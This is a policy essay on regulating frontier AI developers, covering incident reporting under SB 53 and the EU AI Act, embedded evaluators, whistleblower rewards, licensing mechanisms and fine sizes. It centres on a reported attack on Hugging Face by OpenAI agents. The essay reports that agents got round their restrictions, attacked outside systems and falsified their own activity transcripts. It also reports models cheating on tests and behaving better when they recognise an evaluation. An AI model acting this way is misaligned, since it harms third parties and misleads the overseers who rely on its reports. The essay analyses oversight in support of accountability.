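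A register has two weaknesses as a source of information. First, developers would have to register a model only if they wanted to deploy it in the country, so a model used solely for their own research might never appear. A legislature could close this gap by requiring an entry when a large training run begins, which would fit Kolt and colleagues' proposal that governments hear about upcoming runs. Second, developers describe their own risks, so a company that does little testing would have few risks to declare, and it could not be fined for incomplete disclosure if it had disclosed everything it knew. The official could still see its short list of tests and compare it with other companies' longer lists.

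### Who knew what about the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, dates OpenAI's public admission to 21 July.

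Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly four days before OpenAI identified its own software as the attacker. Hugging Face could examine its own systems, but the records of what the agents had been doing were at OpenAI, where somebody still had to connect them with a break-in at another company. OpenAI held this decisive evidence for a week after the attack ended without recognising its significance.

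A law requiring developers to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it would not have led to earlier disclosure, because OpenAI had not yet discovered the incident. Better internal monitoring might have helped, as might a public office that received the victim's report and could order every frontier developer to search its logs for the relevant dates.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, then investigated the attack. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI and more than six weeks after the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and judged that they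 were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, not to steal the answers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the same events as an attempt to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face could not have determined the motive from the damage. That required studying the agents' own records, which METR could do only because OpenAI gave it access.

A court can force a developer to disclose more. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is an allegation, and the number depends on what the state counts as an incident. But if the case proceeds, the state can demand internal documents that OpenAI would never have volunteered.

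### Embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside testers often received a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that much of the danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester cannot examine by questioning a model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

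Some outsiders already had access to more than finished models. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. In 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic risk assessment using internal papers, written answers and interviews with key employees. In September 2026 Amodei and Altman promised broader access.

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive such access. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes three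 tiers of access for evaluators, with METR alone in the top tier and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, in the lowest.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four research organisations as assessors, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. The terms for four of the arrangements show how much the meaning of "embedded" can vary.

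| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | A narrow review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
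| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved staff | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | A handful of models and selected tests | No results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. The NPR report, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;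 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), also says that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts an assessor, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Few employees are likely to contact assessors this way after October's dismissals.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumour but gives it a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the agreement. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that OpenAI may withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it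 is unfavourable. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Developers have some reason to be cautious about giving an evaluator the same access as an employee, because the evaluator becomes another target for anyone who wants the developer's secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, one involving a stolen key to public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

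The evaluators are funded in different ways. Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and in early October Anthropic was discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funds. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to work without developers' fees, at least for now.

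Accenture's position is the most awkward because under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend on the company financially, yet the two firms have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. Unpaid evaluators avoid that conflict, but they still need the developer's permission to enter the building. Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks, but those examiners work for the state, and a bank cannot choose or remove them.

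The most substantial result so far came on 5 November, when METR published an assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff had started work on it several months earlier, before the October announcement. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had most influenced these conclusions, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than the narrow one it described in October.

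Readers can therefore learn what METR concluded and how much evidence is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning. The assessment was still useful because METR partly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had shown METR a private version of its report and extensive internal data, so they disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. A regulator with the same files would face the same difficulty and would need people able to form their own judgement.

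OpenAI's programme has produced less because it is newer. Transluce's six-week pilot was due to start in early December, and Apollo's will last four months. Transluce will be able to test at least one internal-only model. The public will not see those results, even though Apollo's case for embedding rests on dangers that arise before release. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A government would need either a legal power to demand them or a clause in the evaluator's contract allowing the evaluator to share them.

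## Getting private information reported

A legal power to demand documents helps officials only if they know there is something to ask for. If an AI agent breaks out of a test and does damage that nobody traces, the developer may be the only one who knows. It will weigh the consequences of telling the regulator against the risk of being found out later.

The compliance condition applies here too, with failure to report as the violation. Suppose reporting an incident costs a firm $20 million, and one in five concealed incidents is discovered. The expected cost of concealment is then a fifth of what the firm loses if it is discovered, so the firm reports only if that loss exceeds $20 million / 0.2 = $100 million. A legislature can encourage reporting by raising that loss, lowering the cost of reporting or making discovery more likely.

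### Mandatory incident reports

In July 2025 only China and the European Union had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California passed SB 53 that September, and New York and Illinois now have laws that define a reportable incident the same way. The table compares SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), with Article 55 of the EU's AI Act.

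| | SB 53 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" |
| Trigger | Tampering with or theft of a model's weights (its learned parameters), or loss of control, if someone dies or is injured; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer by a model | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
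| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, the police or another suitable authority | The European AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Main gaps | Most triggers require physical harm; reports can be very short | The definition was written for AI products, not the models inside them; unreleased models may fall outside |

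A "catastrophic risk" in SB 53 means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below that threshold, so only the deception trigger could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyze its elements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for LawAI, a legal research institute. OpenAI's agents bypassed their restrictions, which may count as deceiving their developer, but they may have used every means available without hiding anything. The law also excludes tests designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, so that exclusion arguably does not apply. The hardest element to satisfy is the requirement that the incident demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", since a limited loss at one company is far less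 serious than mass casualties.

All of these elements must be present at once, so Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state also said the attack fell below the reporting threshold. The test is circular because the report is supposed to prompt an investigation, but a developer may first have to investigate an incident thoroughly to learn whether it must report it.

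When an incident does qualify, the developer must report only its date, the reason it qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether it involved internal use. Officials would still not know how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the breach went unnoticed or whether the developer had seen similar behaviour before. The penalty for not reporting applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and is at most $1 million, one hundredth of the loss needed in the example.

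OpenAI reported the attack to the European AI Office, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds that a literal reading of the Act might not have required it to. The only relevant trigger for reporting is serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, and LawAI argues that these include attacks by a model as well as on one. Neither the guidelines nor the voluntary Code of Practice, which has similar wording, binds a court.

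The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market. The main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part, and LawAI considers its involvement the more natural trigger for a report. An attack by internal models alone might therefore go unreported.

In May 2026 OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI handled these incidents differently from its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Publicity may also explain it, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI traced it to its own agents,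 which made silence much riskier. For example, if a firm has a four in five chance of being exposed and reporting would cost it $20 million, it will report if exposure would cost it more than $25 million. OpenAI's openness about Hugging Face is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would treat an incident that nobody else had noticed.

LawAI has recommended that California base reporting on observable events instead of judgements about risk. A developer would have to report whenever a model got round its controls or carried out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not anyone was harmed. The duty would cover all of a developer's general-purpose models, since public information does not show whether the main model in the Hugging Face attack passed the computing threshold. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid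 the wider duty by not looking for them.

In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked state agencies how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the reporting duty (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The recommendations include wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), though the legislature would have to enact it. OpenAI itself wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026).

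### Discounts and confidentiality

A regulator can also make reporting cheaper. Suppose the $20 million consists of a $12 million penalty for the failure behind the incident, $5 million in business lost through publicity, and $3 million in legal and staff costs. A 75% discount for prompt reporting cuts the penalty to $3 million and the total to $11 million. If the regulator also keeps the report confidential, the firm avoids the lost business and the total falls to $6 million.

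| What a reporting firm gets | Cost of reporting | Loss needed if 1 in 5 concealed incidents comes out | Loss needed if 1 in 2 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20m | $100m | $40m |
| 75% off the penalty | $11m | $55m | $22m |
| 75% off and confidentiality | $6m | $30m | $12m |

The discount also weakens the firm's incentive to prevent incidents, because it reduces the firm's expected loss from them. Suppose exposure would cost the firm $70 million. Without a discount, it stays silent and expects to lose a fifth of that, $14 million. With the discount, it reports and pays $11 million. The regulator learns about the incident, but the firm's incentive to prevent the next one falls by $3 million. If the loss from exposure were above $100 million, the firm would report without a discount and bear the full $20 million. A heavier penalty for concealment therefore preserves more of the incentive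 to take care, provided that the law allows it and the firm can pay. The regulator should also withdraw the discount once a victim or journalist has exposed the incident, because it then already has the information.

SB 53 has no such discount. The European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This removes one reason for silence, but the report may still reveal a violation that the Commission can punish. LawAI suggests protecting reporters from sanctions through a safe harbour like aviation's. In a weaker version, the AI Office would presume good faith in developers that report all their incidents, and would mostly monitor them instead of penalising them. This version needs only new guidance, but developers have less reason to rely on it because the office could change its mind.

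Confidentiality also limits what the public learns. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the public will receive only an annual summary without names. Officials may share reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. LawAI points out that officials are not allowed to share them with other developers exposed to the same failure, and it recommends sending those companies confidential alerts. Because there are so few frontier developers, rivals may guess whose incident an anonymous alert describes. Officials could reduce that risk by describing only the weakness and its remedy.

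SB 53 restricts the sharing of routine information about internal models even more tightly. Usually every three months, large developers send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. A late amendment removed those assessments from the public disclosure requirements, according to a California Assembly analysis. LawAI notes that the law does not authorise officials to share the summaries, and that developers choose which assessments to conduct. Minimum requirements for the assessments would stop a developer from reporting less by assessing risks less thoroughly.

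The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says SB 53 aims to generate evidence for later policy, which requires someone competent to read the reports. Arnold and Llerena observe that outside experts raised many of the useful questions about the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had described it publicly. If a full report would interfere with containing an incident, they suggest a simple notice first and the details later. Officials could likewise keep a security flaw secret until the developer has fixed it, then publish what other companies need to know.

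### Protecting and paying whistleblowers

Employees can raise the chance that a firm's concealed incident is exposed. Suppose ten people know about the incident and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The loss needed to make the firm report falls from $100 million to about $50 million. The firm can respond by telling fewer people, but then fewer people can work on fixing the problem.

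SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable superior about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. In court, an employee only has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. Shifting the burden of proof helps employees because the employer usually holds the records of why it dismissed someone.

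The protection covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report a violation, but they are less protected if they report something dangerous but legal. Late amendments removed contractors from the protection, according to the California Assembly analysis. The law does not include outside evaluators among the people an employee may safely speak to, so it offers little help to someone in the position Balesni and Korbak described after OpenAI dismissed them.

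SB 53 lets an employee who wins in court recover legal fees, but it offers no reward for reporting. If a legislature added a reward of 30% of the resulting penalty, which is capped at $1 million, the employee would receive at most $300,000. Someone with a one-in-five chance of losing $3 million in unvested shares has an expected loss of $600,000, before counting the damage to their career. A useful reward would have to come from a separate fund or a much larger penalty. It should also depend on prompt reporting, so that nobody gains by waiting for a small problem to grow and draw a larger penalty.

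### Screening

Screening draws out private information without asking for it directly. A car insurer can offer a cheap policy with a high excess (the part of each claim that the driver pays) and a more expensive one with a low excess. Drivers who expect few accidents tend to choose the high excess, and so reveal information about their risk that the insurer could not observe.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI companies. A provider knows how its model tends to behave, while the regulator can only test it from outside. A provider that chooses to pay an entry fee picks a licence from a menu. Each licence sets in advance how the test results will determine the most the provider may charge for its service. The regulator then runs the tests, and the results determine the licence's value, up to a cap.

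The menu must offer each provider whose model complies with the rule at least one licence from which it expects a profit, and no licence from which a provider whose model breaks the rule expects to recover its fee. Every compliant provider then enters the market and all others stay out, a result Singh and colleagues call a perfect market outcome.

If a provider must pay $10 million to apply for a licence worth $100 million, a bad model with an 8% chance of passing by luck would earn $8 million on average, less than the fee, so its provider would not apply. A good model with a 60% chance would earn $60 million on average, so its provider would. In general, to keep bad models out, their chance of passing must not exceed the fee divided by the value of the licence, which is 10% here. If the licence were worth $10 billion and the fee stayed the same, the limit would be one in a thousand. Few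 tests of AI models could credibly meet that limit, so the fee would have to rise with the value of the licence.

A more elaborate menu of licences lets providers bet on their own models. Suppose a model must refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests. The provider's stake starts at the entry fee and changes with each test request. Under a bold licence, a refusal multiplies the stake by 1.1 and a dangerous answer multiplies it by 0.1. Under a cautious licence, the multipliers are 1.01 and 0.91. With the bold licence, the stake grows by an average of 5% per request if the model refuses 95% of requests (0.95 × 1.1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.05), and shrinks by 5% if it refuses 85%. Over 20 independent requests, the average stake would grow to about 2.7 times the fee for the better model and shrink to about a third of it for the worse one, before the cap applies. A confident provider therefore has reason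 to choose the bold licence, while a provider that knows its model is unsafe expects to lose with either.

The paper's main theorem establishes when a suitable menu exists. The set of non-compliant test-result patterns must be closed, meaning it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning any random mixture of two failing patterns also fails. The example counts a model at exactly 90% as failing so that the set is closed. Convexity is harder to achieve because regulators favor checklists.

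Suppose a model must score above 70 on both a cyber test and a biology test. One model scores 100 and 60, and another scores 60 and 100, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of them at random averages 80 on both tests and passes without improving either model. The regulator could fail such mixtures, but it would then also reject an honest provider whose single model scored 80 on both, because the results look the same. Or it could require an average above 80 across the two tests, which satisfies the theorem. But then a model scoring 100 and 65 passes, so strength in one area makes up for a dangerous weakness in the other. That may be acceptable for errors in a customer-service chatbot, but hardly for help with biological weapons.

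Singh and colleagues tested a betting licence on image classifiers that distinguished land birds from water birds. In training, 95% of the water birds appeared against water, so a classifier could do well by looking at the background. The classifier trained to avoid this shortcut earned a licence worth the maximum of 250, while the ordinary one could not recover its fee of 15. However, the regulator in the experiment knew in advance what to look for because it had defined bad behaviour using an ordinary classifier, and a regulator of frontier models often would not have that knowledge.

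The theory also assumes that a provider knows how its model will perform, cares about expected profit, and gains nothing from a model it cannot sell. Frontier developers fit these assumptions poorly, because they are often surprised by their own models and can use them for research without a licence to sell. The mechanism also treats each provider separately, so it leaves out the race with rivals, which could make a developer enter at a loss to avoid falling behind.

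### When the test stops measuring the danger

Any reward for test results also rewards developers who improve their results without improving the model. They can train on similar questions, or test many versions and submit the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. If each of 27 unsafe variants had an independent 10% chance of passing a safety test, the chance that at least one passed would be about 94%, which would turn the losing bet in the licence example into a very good one. The regulator could charge the fee for every attempt and count every result, but only if it knew about private tests.

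Models can also game a test without their developer's help. Arnold and Llerena cite a 2026 METR report that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model that METR had asked to update a web app produced a screenshot of a fake version instead. In the Hugging Face incident, according to LawAI, some agents falsified the transcripts of their own activity, which would have misled an evaluator who relied on them.

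A model that recognises a test is harder to deal with, because its answers may be genuine and still mislead. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers from Apollo and OpenAI, found that models' written reasoning often showed awareness of being evaluated, and found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert misbehaviour. A model that behaves well only when observed gets the same licence as a safe one, and its developer may sincerely expect it to pass. More tests of the same kind would only make the regulator more confident in the wrong answer. Singh and colleagues' method also works with results collected over time, so a regulator could base the licence on samples of real use. Those records belong to the developer, which would have to hand them over unaltered.

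## Setting fines, minimum standards and rewards

A regulator can use tests and incident reports to identify which developer broke a rule, but it also needs a fine of the right size to affect that developer's next decision. Most of the fines that legislatures have set or proposed are too small to deter a frontier developer.

### How large a fine has to be

A legislature can base a fine on the harm a violation risks or on what the violator gains. Suppose skipping a test saves a developer $10 million and creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 billion accident, so the expected harm is $5 million. The regulator catches one violation in four. A fine based on the harm would be $5 million / 0.25 = $20 million. The developer would still skip the test, because it would save $10 million and expect to pay $5 million. A fine based on the gain would have to exceed $10 million / 0.25 = $40 million to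 make the developer run the test.

The harm-based fine makes good economic sense because it lets a firm go ahead when the benefit outweighs the damage. But setting it requires estimating a probability such as one in a thousand, and nobody can do that with confidence for a frontier model. The developer's gain is easier to estimate, because its own sales forecasts are a starting point.

The EU's AI Act instead ties its maximum fine to the size of the company. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission may fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. To do so, it must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

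A developer with a turnover of $40 billion therefore faces a fine of at most $1.2 billion. If releasing a model early is worth $1 billion and the developer has no other losses to fear, the fine deters it only when the chance of being fined exceeds 1/1.2, or 83%. This assumes that the Commission always imposes the maximum. If it usually imposed half, the developer would still gain $400 million even if it were certain to be fined. If a finding against the developer also cost it $800 million in cancelled contracts, the maximum fine would deter it whenever the chance of being fined exceeded 50%.

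Turnover is a rough guide to how much a company gains from a violation. A conglomerate with a turnover of $400 billion, mostly from advertising, faces a maximum fine of $12 billion for a mistake in a small AI division. A company that trains powerful models but sells almost nothing faces a maximum of €15 million, because the percentage sets the limit only when turnover exceeds €500 million. Fast-growing developers also benefit because the limit is based on the previous year's turnover. If a developer's turnover has doubled from $20 billion to $40 billion, the maximum is $600 million, or 1.5% of its current turnover.

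Maximum fines in the United States are much lower. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework, fails to report an incident or makes a prohibited false statement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and up to $10 million per day for disobeying an emergency order. The table applies each maximum to the developer with a $40 billion turnover.

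| Law | Maximum fine | Cost of one violation lasting 30 days | Largest gain this outweighs if the regulator punishes one violation in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15m | $1.2bn | $240m |
| SB 53 | $1m per violation | $1m | $0.2m |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1m | $1m | $0.2m |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3m | $3m | $0.6m |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | $1m per violation per day | $30m | $6m |
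| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | $10m per violation per day | $300m | $60m |

None of these fines would outweigh a $1 billion gain at that rate of punishment. A prosecutor could argue that one early release broke several duties, but even 100 violations of SB 53 would cost only $100 million.

Both states considered higher maximum fines. The California Assembly analysis records that amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million, and New York's legislature first passed a version of RAISE with maximums of $10 million and $30 million. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the vetoed SB 1047 set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and $300 million. That approach at least adjusts the penalty to the stakes of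 the particular model, although the penalty would be small for a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

Under a law like SB 53, developers write their own frameworks, so a large fine for breaking one encourages them to promise less. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by having a federal official set minimum requirements for the frameworks. A legislature that raises the fine should therefore also limit how vague the promises can be.

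### Daily fines and orders to stop

Suppose a developer releases a model without the required tests and earns $10 million a day from it. Unless the fine depends on how long the violation lasts, the developer owes the same amount whether it withdraws the model tomorrow or next year, so it has no financial reason to withdraw it.

A daily fine gives the developer a reason to stop a violation, but only if the fine exceeds the daily gain. If the violation earns an extra $10 million a day, a developer fined $1 million a day would lose only a tenth of that gain and would carry on. Daily fines can also offset slow detection if they run from the first day of the violation instead of the day of discovery. At $1 million a day, a violation hidden for 300 days would then lead to a $300 million fine.

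Violators of the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be far more likely to be sanctioned, because the Secretary of Commerce would address each order to a named company and could check whether it obeyed. The orders could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. For a single continuing violation, a developer that ignored both for their full terms would owe up to $450 million under the first and $900 million under the second. Wilful violations would also be criminal, and executives who might accept a fine at their shareholders' expense would probably be more reluctant to risk prosecution.

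But these orders would be rare. The Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill sets nearly the same threshold of casualties and damage as SB 53. The developer could also demand a hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A release made a few weeks too early would usually fall under the ordinary $1 million rate.

Besides evaluating models and fining developers, the EU can restrict access to its market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). If the $40 billion developer makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, about $670 million a month, a suspension of just under two months would cost it as much revenue as the maximum fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first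 year. He also thinks an order to stop using a system until its compliance is proven could do more damage than a fine. Weijdema works for a vendor and was making a forecast, but the calculation above supports his point about damage.

An order to stop also works on a developer that made an honest mistake, because the regulator can end the danger without changing anyone's motives. The developer can shorten the order by fixing the fault. But European hospitals and businesses that had built the model into their work would also lose access to it. A regulator that fears this disruption may never issue the order, and developers can guess this. The regulator could make the threat more believable by restricting only new customers or the riskiest functions.

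A company that fears these penalties may prefer to obstruct the investigation. Article 101 therefore also allows fines for ignoring a request for documents, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The maximum fine is the same for every violation. If the maximum for obstruction were only €1 million, a developer with something serious to hide would pay it.

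### The EU's first months of enforcement

The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. By early December it had not fined OpenAI or Anthropic over the summer's escapes by AI agents, and its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January.

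The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that one set went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. That set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, and another covered copyright and training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

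OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about the escapes, but the AI Office judged them inadequate, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *AI must remain under human direction*. On 6 November the office sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe.

Virkkunen explained why in an interview reported by ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. The office's resources are also small. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit has 36 staff.

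A detected incident leads to a fine only if the law covers it, and lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers models still in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of this question. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but no court has considered either theory.

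The Commission also has to be willing to act. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that after the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Researchers and campaigners had meanwhile urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind their letter, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

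Each of these obstacles reduces the chance of a fine, and their effects multiply. Suppose the AI Office has a 60% chance of learning enough about a violation, a court has a 50% chance of agreeing that the Act applies, and the Commission has a 50% chance of imposing a fine despite American pressure. The overall chance is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15%, so the maximum fine of $1.2 billion becomes an expected loss of $180 million. The numbers are invented, but they show where effort would help. Settling the legal question in the Commission's favour would double the expected loss, as would raising the maximum fine to 6% of turnover.

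A careful case takes more than four months, so the lack of a fine in that time does not by itself show weak enforcement. The first decision will matter beyond the size of the fine, because every developer will learn from it whether an escape from internal testing counts as a violation.

### When a minimum standard backfires

Fines enforce a standard, but a badly placed standard can do harm even if everyone obeys it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a game between two companies. An upstream developer builds a general-purpose model, and a downstream specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as answering patients' questions for a hospital.

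The regulator moves first by announcing a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The developer then decides how much to invest in the model's safety and performance. The specialist sees the result, adds whatever it chooses and sells the product. The two companies share the revenue, but if either walks away, both get nothing.

The effect already appears in a simple version with safety alone. Let β₀ be the level of safety when the developer hands over the model, and β₁ the level when the product reaches the market. Laufer and colleagues write the payoffs as

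developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where r is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ set the two companies' costs. Each company pays for its own contribution, and each further improvement costs more than the last. Let r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and let the companies split the revenue equally.

Without a minimum standard, the specialist adds 0.25, because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer also adds 0.25, for the same reason. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

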